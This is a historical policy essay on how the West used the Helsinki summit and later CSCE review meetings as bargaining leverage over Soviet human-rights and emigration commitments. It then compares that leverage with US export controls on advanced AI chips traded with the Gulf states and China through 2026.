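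In mid-May the Western delegations offered Moscow a complete set of texts on human contacts and information, to be accepted as a whole, which they called the global initiative. In item-by-item bargaining, a Soviet negotiator could accept each Western compromise and then open the next subject from his original position. Because the texts were now offered together, the compromise on newspapers depended on the Soviet answer about journalists. The initiative was a smaller package within the Helsinki package, and it also gave Brezhnev a quicker way to get his summit.

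At the same time, other governments made the date less certain. In a summary of his talks with Gromyko, which the State Department dates to 20 May, Kissinger complained of too little progress on Basket III and the military measures, and said he had told Gromyko that the July deadline would probably slip. On 26 May the British proposed that the Nine use the prospect of a summer summit "as a form of pressure to obtain concessions". Bürgisser and Zala list France, Italy, West Germany and the Benelux countries as supporters. The Soviet delegation then began to bargain seriously over the global initiative, and the two sides finished the texts within weeks. The offer and the doubts about the date came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed.

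In Basket I, the negotiators still had to agree on how much warning a government would give of large military manoeuvres. In May 1974 the Soviet delegate, Lev Mendelevich, had stated a minimal position, and American officials had told Kissinger what terms they thought everyone might finally accept.

| Term | Soviet position, May 1974 | Compromise the Americans foresaw | Final Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
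| Size of manoeuvre | Army or army corps | Reinforced division or larger | More than 25,000 troops |
| Notice | Five days | 30 days | 21 days |
| Who receives it | Neighbours, in most cases | All participants | All participants |
| Soviet territory covered | A border zone of negotiable width | 700 km from the western frontier | 250 km from the frontier |

The final terms on notice and depth fall between the two columns. The East also got a statement that governments give notice voluntarily, and the West dropped its demand for compulsory notice of troop movements. The British had been willing for over a year to trade these points for Soviet concessions on manoeuvres. This is one of the best-documented trades of the conference, and both sides' concessions were on the same subject.

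Two other demands could have complicated the end of the talks. In the spring of 1975 NATO members threatened not to sign unless Moscow stopped supporting the Communist Party in Portugal, which was moving from dictatorship to its first free elections. Malta insisted on a last clause about the Mediterranean and got it, since any state could withhold its consent. The Geneva stage closed on 21 July, nine days before the leaders met.

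### What paid for what

The documents record few cases in which negotiators traded a clause in one basket for one in another. The clearest is the compromise of July 1974 on laws and regulations. Bahr had considered a more direct trade early in 1973. According to Hakkarainen, Bahr was ready to let the dispute over frontiers come to a head and then offer some flexibility if the Soviets would use their influence on East Germany over humanitarian problems. Bonn's foreign ministry preferred to work through its allies, and the trade did not happen.

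Concessions in Basket II secured almost nothing outside it. The vague Eastern promises roughly balanced the vague Western ones, and the loans and contracts that Moscow wanted did not depend on them. To link the baskets, Western governments mainly used timing. They kept the principles provisional until Basket III was finished, and they kept the summit in doubt until both were. Moscow therefore could not secure the frontier declaration and then abandon the other talks. This linkage influenced whether the other committees produced anything, but delegates worked out the actual terms within each committee.

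The invented figures for recognition and human contacts can illustrate the effect of patience. A package with all the contacts gave the East +4 and the West +3, and one with three quarters of them gave +5 and +1.5. Suppose the East loses 1 point for each season without a summit and the West loses nothing. If the East believes the West will wait two seasons before accepting the weaker text, it expects 5 - 2 = 3 from waiting, so it does better to accept the full version now. The West then gets 1.5 points more than under the weaker text, without offering anything more in return. If the West also loses 1 point a season, holding out for two seasons and then settling for the weaker text leaves it with 1.5 - 2 = -0.5, so the East has much less reason to believe it will wait. The hardening of February 1975 fits this second case, and the movement after May fits the first.

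By holding out, the West mainly gained more detail in Basket III. Basket III itself existed because of the exchange at Dipoli and Soviet interest in the frontier principles. Even on detail, the results were uneven. Between January and July 1975 the West obtained a fairly specific text on journalists, but only an expression of hope on radio jamming.

The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. British diplomats, in a summary that Bürgisser and Zala publish, considered the unity and determination of the Nine and of NATO by far the most important factors, with help from the neutrals on Basket III. They thought the Soviet leaders had "paid quite a high price" for the propaganda value of Helsinki. In his memoir, *To Helsinki*, John Maresca, the deputy head of the American delegation, gives more weight to Brezhnev's impatience and to American help at difficult moments. Hakkarainen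 could find no evidence for one of the memoir's stories, that Bonn had demanded the French seating order at Dipoli. But the plan that Elliott sent home in July 1973 supports both accounts on the main point, because it shows that diplomats did not invent the West's use of the summit afterwards.

The French negotiator Jacques Andréani argued in his later book on Helsinki, *Le Piège* ("The Trap"), that Moscow had been caught by a conference it had devised. *CSCE Testimonies* (Němcová 2013) collects the recollections of nine diplomats and officials, including Andréani and Yuri Dubinin, the second-ranking Soviet delegate. Dubinin's conduct at the time suggests that he saw the bargain as a matter for a few large powers. In June 1974 he told the American ambassador that the success of a compromise prepared by Washington and Moscow now depended on the American delegation. In January 1975 he offered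 the British secret bilateral talks. Kissinger complained that the Russians offered these to everyone, trying each ally in turn to get one to change another's position. The nine members of the European Community co-ordinated closely enough to limit what Dubinin could gain this way.

Historians differ mostly over why each side wanted what it did. Daniel Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) attributes the Western demands to the Nine's belief that respect for human rights was part of being European, and Soviet acceptance to a desire for international legitimacy. Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) also makes legitimacy central, and credits Western negotiators with getting most of what they wanted while Brezhnev staked his prestige on a successful finish. Thomas explains well why the Nine kept asking for visas and newspapers that brought them no material gain, but he explains less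 well the timing of Soviet concessions, which followed the summit calendar more closely than any change in Soviet beliefs.

The Soviet leaders had another reason to give way. Dobrynin recalled in his memoir, *In Confidence*, that several members of the Politburo were alarmed when they read the humanitarian provisions in full. Gromyko told them that the agreement on frontiers was the great gain, and that on everything else the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

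## Getting the promises kept after signature

Western leaders delivered most of their side of the Helsinki bargain on 1 August 1975 by signing the principle on frontiers, but Moscow had yet to deliver most of its side.

The West's main means of getting the Soviet Union to keep its promises was an agreement to meet again. The signatories had agreed to hold "a thorough exchange of views" on how they had carried out the Final Act, first at Belgrade in 1977. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry 1993), a history published by the American National Defense University, notes that the neutral states had wanted binding provisions of this kind to secure a continuing voice in European affairs. At each follow-up meeting, Soviet diplomats would have to listen to complaints about refused visas. They would also bring new requests that needed everyone's consent, so the West would again have something to withhold.

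### The monitors and the arrests

Citizens whose requests officials had refused were best placed to judge Soviet performance. Soviet newspapers had printed the Final Act, and on 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov announced in Moscow that he and ten others would monitor how the Soviet Union observed it. They relied on Principle VII, which confirmed the right of individuals to "know and act upon" their rights. The group took complaints from citizens, checked them where it could, and sent its reports by registered mail to Brezhnev and to the embassies of the other signatories. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year. In January 1977 about 300 Czechoslovak citizens launched Charter 77, which reported on their own government in the same way.

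The authorities treated this as subversion. Soviet police arrested Orlov early in 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Another founder, Anatoly (later Natan) Shcharansky, got thirteen years. Czechoslovak police arrested the playwright Václav Havel, a spokesman for Charter 77. By the end of 1981 only three members of the Moscow group were still free in the Soviet Union, and they closed it in September 1982, after it had produced 195 reports. Its members' prison sentences were by then among the clearest breaches of the Final Act.

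Congress created the Helsinki Commission in June 1976, over the Ford White House's objections, to document violations. Its members included both legislators and administration officials, and Kissinger disliked it partly because the legislators could outvote the officials in public. The United States then became the most insistent critic of Soviet compliance.

### Belgrade, 1977 to 1978

Some results came before the Belgrade meeting opened. The Czechoslovak government settled 13 of 20 outstanding American family cases that involved children, and declared an amnesty for people who had left after 1968. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 1,150 a month in 1976 to about 1,800. Fry thinks the governments were trying to improve their records before public scrutiny. The timing supports him, but Soviet emigration kept rising for more than a year after the meeting closed, so Moscow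 must have had other reasons too.

At a preparatory session that summer, Western delegations secured a rule that the meeting could not end without a concluding document and a date and place for the next one. Senator Claiborne Pell accused the Soviet side of trying to "escape forward" by offering new proposals to avoid discussing old promises. President Carter sent Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, who named individual prisoners and the governments that held them. The Soviet ambassador, Yuli Vorontsov, called this intervention in internal affairs and threatened to break up the meeting. He also attacked unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States, which weakened his argument because he was himself criticizing another state's domestic conduct.

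A trade between security and human rights was possible. Brezhnev wanted special consultations on military détente, and Yugoslavia, Romania and Sweden proposed a more modest working group on military confidence-building. The United States and its allies refused any security group without equivalent progress on human rights, while the Soviet delegation refused any mention of human rights in the concluding document. Delegates considered more than 90 proposals and adopted none. The document of March 1978 recorded that they had met and disagreed, and scheduled another meeting for Madrid in 1980. Rudolf Bindschedler, who led the Swiss delegation, described the result as 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

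Some participants blamed Goldberg's manner. Albert Sherer, who had negotiated the Final Act and served in Goldberg's delegation, thought the United States could have stood by its principles without alienating its allies. West European diplomats, whose governments were getting people out of the East through quieter diplomacy, felt betrayed. But the Soviets also rejected a compromise draft from the neutral states, so a softer tone would probably not have produced a much better text. Linking the issues let each side block what the other wanted, and the West gained little except another meeting.

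### Madrid, 1980 to 1983

Soviet compliance worsened before the next meeting, in Madrid. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 the authorities banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. On 20 August Moscow resumed jamming the Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle. Police had made more than 150 arrests over human rights in six months. At the preparatory talks the Soviet delegation tried to cut the time for reviewing compliance. The negotiators stopped the conference clock just before midnight to gain time. The West got a six-week review but gave up the guarantee of another meeting after Madrid.

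Moscow again wanted a military conference. The Warsaw Pact proposed one in Warsaw on détente and disarmament, while France proposed one on confidence-building measures that would apply from the Atlantic to the Urals, far beyond the 250-kilometre strip in the Final Act. Three weeks after taking office, the Reagan administration backed the French plan. The United States and its allies insisted on substantial human rights commitments in the same document. Moscow used linkage too, refusing to agree to a date for the next review meeting until it was sure of a security conference.

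On 13 December 1981, the Polish government imposed martial law. When the delegates returned in February, Western representatives sat through the drafting sessions in silence, and in March the meeting adjourned for eight months. NATO governments had said they would resume negotiations only if Warsaw released prisoners, held a dialogue with the Solidarity trade union and the Church, and ended martial law. Warsaw had not met these conditions by the autumn, but the Western delegations resumed anyway. Like Bonn's 1970 demand for progress between the two German states, the conditions lasted only as long as the governments that set them were willing to go without a conference.

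In March 1983 the neutral and non-aligned states presented a revised draft. The Soviet Union accepted it on condition that it stayed unchanged. The West wanted to alter four words and add passages on radio jamming and on a meeting about human contacts. It objected, for example, to a phrase encouraging "genuine and positive efforts" to implement the Final Act, because Soviet officials could say that Orlov's efforts were neither. In June the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, proposed a compromise, and on 1 July the Soviet delegation accepted the meeting on human contacts that it had opposed. NATO was due to begin deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe that autumn. Moscow and Bonn had opposite aims over the missiles, but both wanted a security conference first because each expected it to help its own side.

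| Madrid, September 1983 | What it provided |
| --- | --- |
| Chiefly for the Soviet Union | A security conference at Stockholm from January 1984 |
| Chiefly for the West | Meetings on human rights (Ottawa, 1985) and human contacts (Bern, 1986) |
| Added to the Final Act | Decisions on marriage and family reunification normally within six months; fees in line with monthly incomes; no loss of job, housing or benefits for applying |
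| Left out | A ban on jamming; protection for journalists against expulsion over what they wrote |

This is the clearest exchange across baskets in any of the review meetings. The Stockholm conference produced binding rules on notice and inspection of military exercises in 1986. The West got mostly text and meetings in return. The text did close gaps in the Final Act, for example by replacing "reasonable time" with a six-month limit, but that was of little use to a family if the answer was no. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from 51,320 people in 1979 to 1,314 in 1983 and 896 in 1984. Hechenblaikner and Brait, in *Freedom and Security* (2026), a collection on the Vienna meeting, conclude that neither Belgrade nor Madrid can count as a success, and on Soviet conduct they are right.

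### Three meetings on one subject each

The Ottawa meeting, held over six weeks in May and June 1985, discussed only human rights. Western delegations criticised the treatment of dissidents. The Soviet ambassador, Vsevolod Sofinskii, argued that good relations between states lead to respect for human rights, while the West held that respect for human rights leads to good relations. He rejected both the Western and the neutral states' drafts of a final document. A forum on culture in Budapest that autumn also ended without a final document.

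In the spring of 1986, thirty-four states at the Bern meeting accepted a compromise on human contacts from the neutral states, and only the United States refused. The American ambassador, Michael Novak, called the text a "pale imitation" of the Western proposal and said that some provisions were weaker than those already in force. His refusal disappointed governments in both Eastern and Western Europe.

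Rozanne Ridgway, the American assistant secretary of state for European affairs, suggested to the Helsinki Commission that the West had little leverage at these meetings because they dealt with a single basket. Ottawa fits her explanation well, because the Soviet delegation had nothing to gain there by conceding. Bern fits it less well, since Moscow was ready to sign and Washington was not, though a side without leverage should expect a weak text. The Stockholm conference also had a single subject, but it succeeded because both blocs wanted something within that subject. Belgrade covered every basket and failed. A wide agenda therefore helps only when the other side wants something on it enough to make concessions in return.

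Bern did help some families. The Soviet Union used the occasion to settle the cases of about 200 people. Bulgaria resolved 12 of 18 American cases the week before the meeting opened, and by 1 June Romania had approved the emigration of nearly 1,200 people on an American list. Governments evidently found it easier to release named people than to accept a rule that would let others follow.

### Vienna, 1986 to 1989

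The Soviet Union, led by Mikhail Gorbachev since March 1985, came to Vienna in November 1986 with larger requests. Its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, surprised the delegates by offering to host a conference on human rights in Moscow, and Poland proposed new talks on reducing conventional forces. The American ambassador, Warren Zimmermann, answered that US consent to the Moscow conference would depend on Soviet behavior. Shcharansky, by now free, had advised the Helsinki Commission to keep the accords but allow no progress in any basket until there was progress in the third. Fry says this essentially became the American position.

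Moscow released Orlov from exile shortly before the meeting. But on 8 December the dissident Anatoly Marchenko died in a Soviet prison, and the Soviet and Bulgarian delegations walked out when Zimmermann observed a moment's silence for him. Nine days later Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov to tell him he could return to Moscow. New emigration rules followed in January 1987.

The drafting moved more slowly than the releases. By March 1988 Soviet diplomats had attached more than 200 amendments to a compromise text on Basket III. Moscow had freed 300 political prisoners, but a similar number remained in custody, including 13 Helsinki monitors. Jewish emigration had stopped rising. The neutral states proposed a full draft in May. After Reagan and Gorbachev met in Moscow, the Soviet delegation accepted it on 5 August, but the negotiators worked on it for five more months.

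In the January 1989 document, the signatories promised to decide on family reunification within three months, respect the rights of monitors and allow direct reception of foreign radio. They also set up a standing procedure for raising human rights cases between meetings. Moscow had already stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America in 1987, and Radio Liberty in late 1988. Moscow got its human rights conference, but only in 1991, as the last of three after Paris in 1989 and Copenhagen in 1990, so Western governments could watch its conduct in the meantime.

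Vienna was the first review meeting during which Soviet practice improved substantially, but it was not the only channel. The Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989* describes how the two superpowers set up joint groups during George Shultz's visit to Moscow in April 1987 to discuss individual humanitarian cases, under deputies to the two foreign ministers. A family that left in 1988 may have received its visa because of Vienna, these groups or the new Soviet rules.

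### Counting those who left

Jewish emigration is the best yearly measure of Soviet performance on human contacts. The figures below come from the National Conference on Soviet Jewry. Fry reports them up to 1987, and a JTA news report, *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*, gives those for 1988 and 1989. Other counts differ a little; a government paper in the Reagan Library gives 13,209 for 1975, twelve fewer than the National Conference.

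| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events that may have affected the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 13,022 | Improving relations with Washington and Bonn |
| 1972 | 31,681 | Moscow summit; tax on educated emigrants |
| 1973 | 34,733 | Congress considers making trade conditional on emigration |
| 1974 | 20,628 | Congress approves the condition |
| 1975 | 13,221 | Moscow repudiates its American trade agreement; Final Act |
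| 1976 | 14,261 | First monitoring groups |
| 1977 | 16,736 | Arrests of monitors; Belgrade meeting opens |
| 1978 | 28,864 | Belgrade closes; courts sentence Orlov and Shcharansky |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Strategic arms treaty signed in June; Afghanistan invaded in December |
| 1980 | 21,471 | Western sanctions; Madrid opens |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Martial law in Poland |
| 1982 | 2,688 | Madrid adjourns for eight months |
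| 1983 | 1,314 | Madrid document |
| 1984 | 896 | Stockholm conference opens |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Gorbachev takes office; Ottawa and Budapest |
| 1986 | 914 | Bern; Vienna opens |
| 1987 | 8,155 | New emigration rules |
| 1988 | 18,965 | Moscow accepts the neutral draft at Vienna |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Vienna document |

The popular explanation that Moscow allowed more emigration when relations with Washington were good, and less when they were bad, fits the early 1970s and early 1980s. It doesn't fit 1976 to 1979, when emigration more than tripled while relations deteriorated quickly. Moscow may have been generous in those years because it hoped for trade benefits and an arms treaty. It may also have wanted to look better after the Belgrade meeting.

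Soviet leaders may have decided to cut Jewish emigration months before the invasion of Afghanistan, which, with the sanctions that followed, is usually blamed for the fall after 1979. According to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*, researchers at the National Conference concluded that the decision was made in the highest Soviet circles in the summer of 1979. They had no record of it and inferred it from a steady drop in departures, which had been running at about 4,000 a month. If they were right, the sanctions cannot have caused the first part of the fall, though they removed a reason to reverse it. Soviet officials claimed that nearly everyone who wished to leave had gone, but the departures of 1989 show that this was false.

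Ethnic Germans are a useful comparison because the pressure for their release came mainly from Bonn, through quiet talks and trade. West German records show about 6,000 arriving from the Soviet Union in 1975 and nearly 10,000 in 1976. The number fell gradually to about 7,000 in 1980, dropped below 500 in 1985 and exceeded 14,000 in 1987. German emigration reached its 1970s peak three years before Jewish emigration did, which suggests that Moscow treated the two groups partly as separate cases. But emigration by both groups almost stopped in the mid-1980s and picked up again in 1987. A general change in Soviet policy explains this better than anything Washington or Bonn did separately.

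### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In 1972 the Soviet government imposed a "diploma tax" on emigrants with higher education, which fell heavily on Jews. Congress responded with the Jackson-Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974. According to *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005), a survey for Congress, it made free emigration a key condition for restoring certain trade benefits to countries without market economies. The president could waive the condition a year at a time if that would promote emigration. Moscow took the proposal seriously, and the Politburo discussed it in a closed session on 20 March 1973, according to The Forward, a Jewish newspaper in New York.

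The immediate result was poor. Annual emigration fell by 62 per cent between 1973 and 1975, and in January 1975 Moscow repudiated its 1972 trade agreement. But Congress had also reduced what it was offering. The encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* describes a separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III, which capped American credits at $300 million over four years and barred them for oil and gas development. The Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, and nobody can tell how they would have responded to the emigration condition if that much had been on offer.

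The amendment also cost Moscow less than its sponsors hoped. JTA's *Jackson-Vanik Measure Failed to Put Dent in U.S.-Soviet Trade* cites State Department reports that trade had grown vastly despite the restrictions, while Jewish emigration continued at just over 1,000 a month.

Supporters of the Jackson-Vanik amendment point to later emigration figures. In JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, American campaigners credit the amendment with the release of many tens of thousands of Jews because it expressed the American commitment so clearly. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* links the surges of 1978–79 and 1989–91 to periods when Moscow wanted trade benefits. Romania offers better evidence. It accepted the terms in 1975, and low American tariffs on its goods then depended on a yearly waiver, so it had a reason Moscow lacked to settle family cases.

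Richard Nixon later argued that Soviet leaders conceded more in private than in public, and that the amendment was a great blunder. Events in 1972 and 1973, before it became law, partly support him. But private dealing had not prevented the diploma tax, and the threat of legislation may have helped people leave in 1973. Scholars remain divided, according to Nativ Education's *Anat Zalmanson-Kuznetsov*, citing a 2005 study by Lazin.

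The Jackson-Vanik amendment was an American law, and Moscow could reject its terms without breaking its word. After Brezhnev signed the Final Act in August 1975, a Soviet official who refused a family visit without good reason was going back on a Soviet promise, and 34 other governments could complain. But the amendment attached a definite penalty to refusal, which the Final Act did not. The amendment was also hard to remove, and Congress stopped applying it to Russia only in December 2012, more than twenty years after mass emigration had begun. Annual waivers softened this, but a government deciding whether to meet such a condition would want to know that meeting it would end the penalty.

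### Did Moscow pay?

One argument that it did is that about 111,000 Jews and nearly 35,000 ethnic Germans left the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1979, although the West had given up little in return. Eastern governments also settled family cases in clusters just before or during the review meetings at Belgrade, Bern and Vienna, which is hard to explain as coincidence. The promises became more exact too. Families could expect a decision in a "reasonable time" under the Final Act, within six months after Madrid and within three after Vienna. According to an explainer in Kyiv Post, the Soviet Union and its allies had to address human rights to advance their own interests.

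On the other side, about 100,000 Jews left the Soviet Union between 1971 and 1974, before there was a Final Act, so the later 111,000 may owe little to it. Fewer than 7,000 left from 1982 to 1986, when stronger promises were in force. If the 1979 figure counts as full performance, then 1978, 1979 and 1980 were the only years between 1975 and 1987 that passed the one-third share the West needed in the last version of the invented bargain. Over the same period Moscow destroyed the monitoring groups and resumed jamming. Performance recovered only when a new leader wanted more openness at home and better relations with Washington, and those aims would have given him reasons to issue visas without any conference.

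The second case is stronger on emigration numbers. The review meetings could speed up the release of people on a list, but they did not stop emigration from collapsing, and no Western concession at Madrid restored it. The first case is stronger on the wording and on individual families, and the West had given up little enough that even these gains were worthwhile. The meetings also kept the claims under discussion, so when Moscow became willing to make concessions, Western diplomats already had lists of names, draft rules and a conference that the Soviet leaders wanted to host.

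The other Warsaw Pact governments can be compared with the Soviet Union, since they approved the same Vienna document in January 1989. Romania announced that it would not be bound by provisions it considered inadequate. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany began new crackdowns soon after the meeting, and East German guards kept shooting at people who tried to cross the border. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, let out more Jews that year than in any earlier year on record. The promises were identical, so the difference lay in what each government wanted. Western delegates criticised these four Soviet allies at the Paris conference that May and June, with little immediate effect.

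## What access to AI chips has been traded for so far

At Helsinki the West could bargain because Moscow wanted a summit that only Western leaders could give it. The United States has comparable leverage through the chips that companies use to train and run the largest AI models. Nvidia designs most of the best ones and a Taiwanese company manufactures them, but American law still applies to them because the manufacturing depends on American technology. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to China from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

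### What the controls cover

The first rule covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A revision in October 2023 closed gaps that Nvidia had used to sell slightly altered chips. The bureau said both rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips because of their military value.

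BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the 2023 revision, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a TPP just under 2,400, which kept it outside the rule.

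A licence is a more flexible bargaining tool than recognition of a frontier. Officials can grant it to one buyer, attach conditions, and refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks them. But Washington has little control over chips that have already arrived.

Until recently it also let Chinese companies rent time in other countries on the best chips, which they could not lawfully buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If that is right, Washington was withholding much less computing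 power than its rules on shipments implied.

### Chips for the Gulf

The October 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. American officials feared that Gulf companies would pass chips or computing power on to China. The Gulf governments wanted the chips for national AI industries and had plenty of money, so both sides had something to trade.

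The first bargain was formally between two companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family. G42 had also had close ties to Chinese suppliers until shortly before the deal, and had begun removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible AI, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Later that year the US government licensed chips for a Microsoft data centre in the Emirates, on condition that Microsoft kept out staff from countries under American arms embargoes.

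President Trump greatly expanded the exchange when he visited the region in May 2025. He and the Emirati president announced a partnership that included a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return the Emirates promised to align their national security regulations with Washington's and to protect American technology from diversion. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia announced chip purchases for its new state company, Humain, during the same trip.

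Deliveries took longer. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had received licences that September to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the Emirates. Later that month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. That was roughly a third of G42's annual share in the reported plan. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the full terms.

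The public knows more about what the Gulf companies may buy than about how anyone checks their promises. Washington licenses the chips in stages, so it can at least withhold the next shipment, and the slow approvals suggest that it did not treat the May 2025 announcements as a finished deal. These deals do exchange access to compute for security promises, but the promises mostly concern who may handle or use the hardware. The governments have not published any promise by the Emirates or Saudi Arabia to limit or test dangerous models. The American investment also makes it hard to judge how much Washington valued the security promises on their own.

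### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a general scheme of the same kind, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It divided countries into three groups and offered access to more chips to companies and governments that accepted American security conditions.

| Group | Access to advanced chips | Main conditions |
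| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States and 18 close allies | No national limit | Companies based there could get a general authorisation to build abroad, with at most 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027 | Governments that signed an arrangement on export controls and technology security could double the limit, and companies that met the security standard could buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years |
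| China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes | Licences refused in practice | None that would have opened access |

To qualify for the larger quantities of chips, a data-centre operator had to meet the cybersecurity standard that American agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. The operator had to screen staff, guard its buildings, and accept reporting and inspection requirements as well. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Washington came closest to trading chips for AI safety when it set security conditions for storing these weights, because a stolen model could be dangerous no matter who had it.

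Other governments could accept or decline the scheme's terms but had no part in writing them, so it resembled a standing offer more than a negotiated package. Allies and American companies protested, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump was in Riyadh that day promoting the Saudi deals. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed the country groups, the control on weights and the authorisation for data centres in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". Nobody therefore knows whether governments would have signed the security arrangements to double their limits, or whether inspectors could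 have checked compliance. Trump kept the idea of exchanging chips for security but preferred to negotiate with one government at a time, which left him free to ask for investment as well.

### The H20 and rare earths

Washington has used chips differently with China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed an export licence, which stopped sales of the chip to China. In response to American tariffs, China had just restricted exports of several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. After talks in Geneva and London, Beijing agreed to speed up its rare-earth export licences, and Washington lifted new restrictions on chip-design software. In July Nvidia said that the administration had promised to grant licences for the H20.

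Two cabinet members described this as an exchange. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the H20 to the agreement on magnets, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it a negotiating chip that Washington had used in Geneva and London. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the decision, which was unpopular, so they may have wanted to present it as a concession that got something in return. But the link is easy to believe, because both governments were loosening controls they had imposed in the same weeks of April.

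Beijing had reason to see this as the lifting of a threat rather than an offer, because Chinese companies could buy the H20 freely until April 2025. Washington had taken that access away and was asking for something in exchange for restoring it.

In August Trump also got Nvidia and its rival AMD to agree to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such chips in China. Chinese regulators meanwhile summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, almost all of it to China, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

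Access to the chips was traded first for minerals and then for money. Neither government announced any condition on how Chinese companies would use the chips, what models they would train or how they would test those models.

Chips and minerals stayed linked that autumn. In September Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and in October Beijing responded by greatly widening its controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping suspended both measures when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Each government controlled something the other needed and could reimpose its restrictions. Beijing also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for wider chip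 controls.

### The H200 and the missing orders

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and about the same TPP, which is more than six times the H20's. Trump wrote that Xi had responded positively. He did not name anything that China had promised in return.

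The Commerce Department set the terms for exporting AI chips to China in January 2026. It would consider applications one by one instead of presuming refusal, and total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the maker sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than declared. Buyers had to show that they screened their own customers and did not serve the military. These conditions protected American supply and were meant to keep the chips from the Chinese armed forces. They did not limit which models buyers could train, or require buyers to test models for danger or report accidents.

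Demand was again weak. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

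Chinese companies may still want American chips despite ordering few, since Beijing has reason to steer them towards domestic suppliers. Analysts at GZERO Media cite smuggling as evidence that China still depends on American chips while it invests heavily in replacing them, and the large market in rented computing power supports their view. But the weak orders mean that Washington may get very little in exchange for licensing a second-tier chip. Beijing would probably value the newest chips or secure remote access more, and Washington has been least willing to offer those.

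### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The US and Chinese governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which produced no agreement. They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to hold a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials planned talks for September, which would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

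Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, observed that trade negotiators now co-ordinated most AI questions, whereas diplomats and science officials had shaped the first round of talks. They thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often, and they expected the dialogue to focus more on export controls and the governance of models. If they had been right, the two sides might have used the talks to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

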